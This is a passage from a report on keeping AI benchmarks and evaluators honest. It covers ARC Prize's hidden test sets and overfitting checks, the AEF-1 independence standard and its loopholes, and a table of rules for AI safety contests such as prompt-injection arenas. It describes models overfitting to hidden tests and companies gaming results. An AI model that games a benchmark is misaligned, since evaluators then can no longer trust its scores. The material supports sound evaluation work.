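The ARC Prize Foundation uses the semi-private games to rank commercial models. Most of these run on their developers' computers, so the foundation has to send the hidden games to those companies. Its *ARC Prize Verified* says that the companies must agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. The foundation therefore replaces the benchmark roughly once a year. Only a few trusted parties have access to the fully private set, which the foundation uses for its prize competition.

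A model can also learn the format of a hidden test without any of its items leaking. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes signs of this in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The ARC Prize Foundation gave the model puzzles as grids of numbers without explaining that each number stood for a colour, but the model's reasoning used the right colours. It had evidently learned the format from public puzzles. A guardrail could likewise become good at blocking a benchmark's style of attack without its developer seeing the hidden attacks.

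#### Checking for overfitting

The foundation compares scores on public and hidden tasks before it verifies a program from the community. For ARC-AGI-2, where it designed the two sets to be about equally hard, the scores must be within three percentage points of each other. The allowance is 10 points for ARC-AGI-1 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3, whose public and hidden sets differ more in difficulty.

The three-point limit looks too strict for a small test. Suppose each set has 120 tasks, and a program built without cheating has a 90% chance of solving each one. Its two scores would differ by more than three points over 40% of the time by chance alone. A large gap is still a good reason to investigate. The check also misses a program whose developer has seen both sets, since it would do well on both, so a small gap doesn't prove that the test is still secret.

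#### Sponsors, badges and penalties

The foundation accepts donations from AI companies but promises them no access to hidden tasks and no influence over methods or timing. Staff and board members must disclose shares, advisory roles, and previous or pending jobs at a company whose models they test, and must stay out of decisions about it. When the foundation tests an unreleased model, it publishes the result within 30 days of the model's release. A panel of three academics reviews the policy, but not every result.

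Companies may display the ARC Prize Foundation's badge only next to their own verified scores. *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* explains that unverified claims had been causing confusion. If a company manipulates its results, the foundation can remove them, announce the removal, and permanently ban the company.

The foundation generally verifies commercial models only if their makers earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that companies with many customers are under pressure to make models that work well in general. That seems optimistic, since Baidu was a very large company when its researchers exceeded ImageNet's submission limit. The foundation also spends at most $10,000 on each run and reports a single run, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

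A public agency could hold the hidden items instead. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests AI models on data their developers haven't seen. Public funding would remove the dependence on AI companies' donations, but the items could still leak whenever the agency tested a model on its developer's computers.

### Standards for independent evaluators

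Good rules for products help little if the person running the test has a reason to favour one of them. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard for outside tests of AI systems. Transluce, a research group that does such tests itself, founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance*.

According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), AEF-1 requires evaluators to have enough access, computing power and time. They must also control what they test, how they test it and how they present the results. Evaluators fill in a checklist so readers can easily compare evaluations.

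#### Gaps in AEF-1

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has many loopholes. On the checklist, evaluators report whether anyone working on the evaluation is employed by the developer or a direct competitor during that work. Someone who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no.

Bak-Coleman's best example is an assessment of Anthropic that the research organisation METR published in November 2026. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR still answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman found this in METR's own disclosures, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed it. Scientific journals usually ask about past years as well, and *PNAS* asks about the previous four.

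AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which OpenAI named as one of its assessors in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. He acknowledges that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

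The forum could close both gaps with a few extra questions. It would find it harder to answer Bak-Coleman's broader complaint, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), that many of the forum's 12 members share staff and funders with one another and with the AI industry.

Few people have the expertise to be evaluators, and many of those who do have worked for AI companies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, therefore consider it impractical to ban everyone with past connections to these companies. They suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before they join a company they have assessed. Rotation reduces the effect of friendships with company staff but loses experience. A waiting period removes the temptation to favour a company in the hope of an immediate job there, but it makes evaluators harder to recruit.

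#### Other business with the companies

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. The heads of FAR.AI and Artificial Analysis were among those who signed it, in a personal capacity.

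If such a test applied to contests, Gray Swan would probably fail because it sells testing to companies it also ranks. FAR.AI is harder to judge because it tests models for OpenAI but accepts no more than 10% of its revenue from developers, and the letter doesn't define "significant".

Evaluators who turn down commercial work need other funding. An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic funding unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies contribute to a common fund. This would weaken an evaluator's financial ties to any one company. It would not protect an evaluator whose findings embarrassed the whole industry, unless someone other than the companies decided how to spend the money.

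Dependence can come from being unable to run a test, as well as from money or employment. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by a network of government AI institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute designed tasks for one of the tests, but there is no record that it ran any models. Similarly, an outside adviser to an AI safety contest may greatly improve the scenarios but be unable to rerun the test if it doubts the result.

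These questions will matter more if governments make outside evaluation compulsory, because a company that must have an audit has an even stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

### Matching the rules to the challenges

Most of these rules suit more than one kind of challenge. The main exception is hiding test items, which does not suit a live contest, where attackers create the items as they go, but is useful when organisers replay old attacks or run a static test. The table is current as of early December 2026 and includes the rankings that organisations build from such tests.

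| Rule | Problem it addresses | Where it fits best | Use in AI safety challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on benchmark specials | Entries that no customer can buy or would want to use | Contests between guardrails or models on sale | Partly. The 2024 academic contest rejected defences that stopped a model from answering ordinary questions |
| Independent audit before publication | Errors and bias that readers can't see | All formats, especially a firm's challenge to its own product | No full example known. UK AISI and CAISI advised on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and receive its data |
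| Review by competitors | Tricks that only a specialist would notice | Contests with several vendors | Informally. Three developers commented on the Arena's paper |
| Preview label and later retest | Results for unreleased products | Attack-only contests | No example known |
| Limits on advertising | Claims that leave out the conditions of the test | All formats | No example known |
| Notes on faulty results | Problems that come to light after publication | Any lasting ranking | Partly. Gray Swan's tracker has a public log of changes |
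| Hidden test items | Training on the test | Replays and static tests | Yes, in AILuminate and in Gray Swan's and Lakera's benchmarks |
| Comparison of public and hidden scores | Overfitting | Replays and static tests | No example known as a condition of entry |
| Limits on the host's business with entrants | Favouring a client | All formats with an outside host | Partly. FAR.AI, which runs a leaderboard, caps its revenue from developers |
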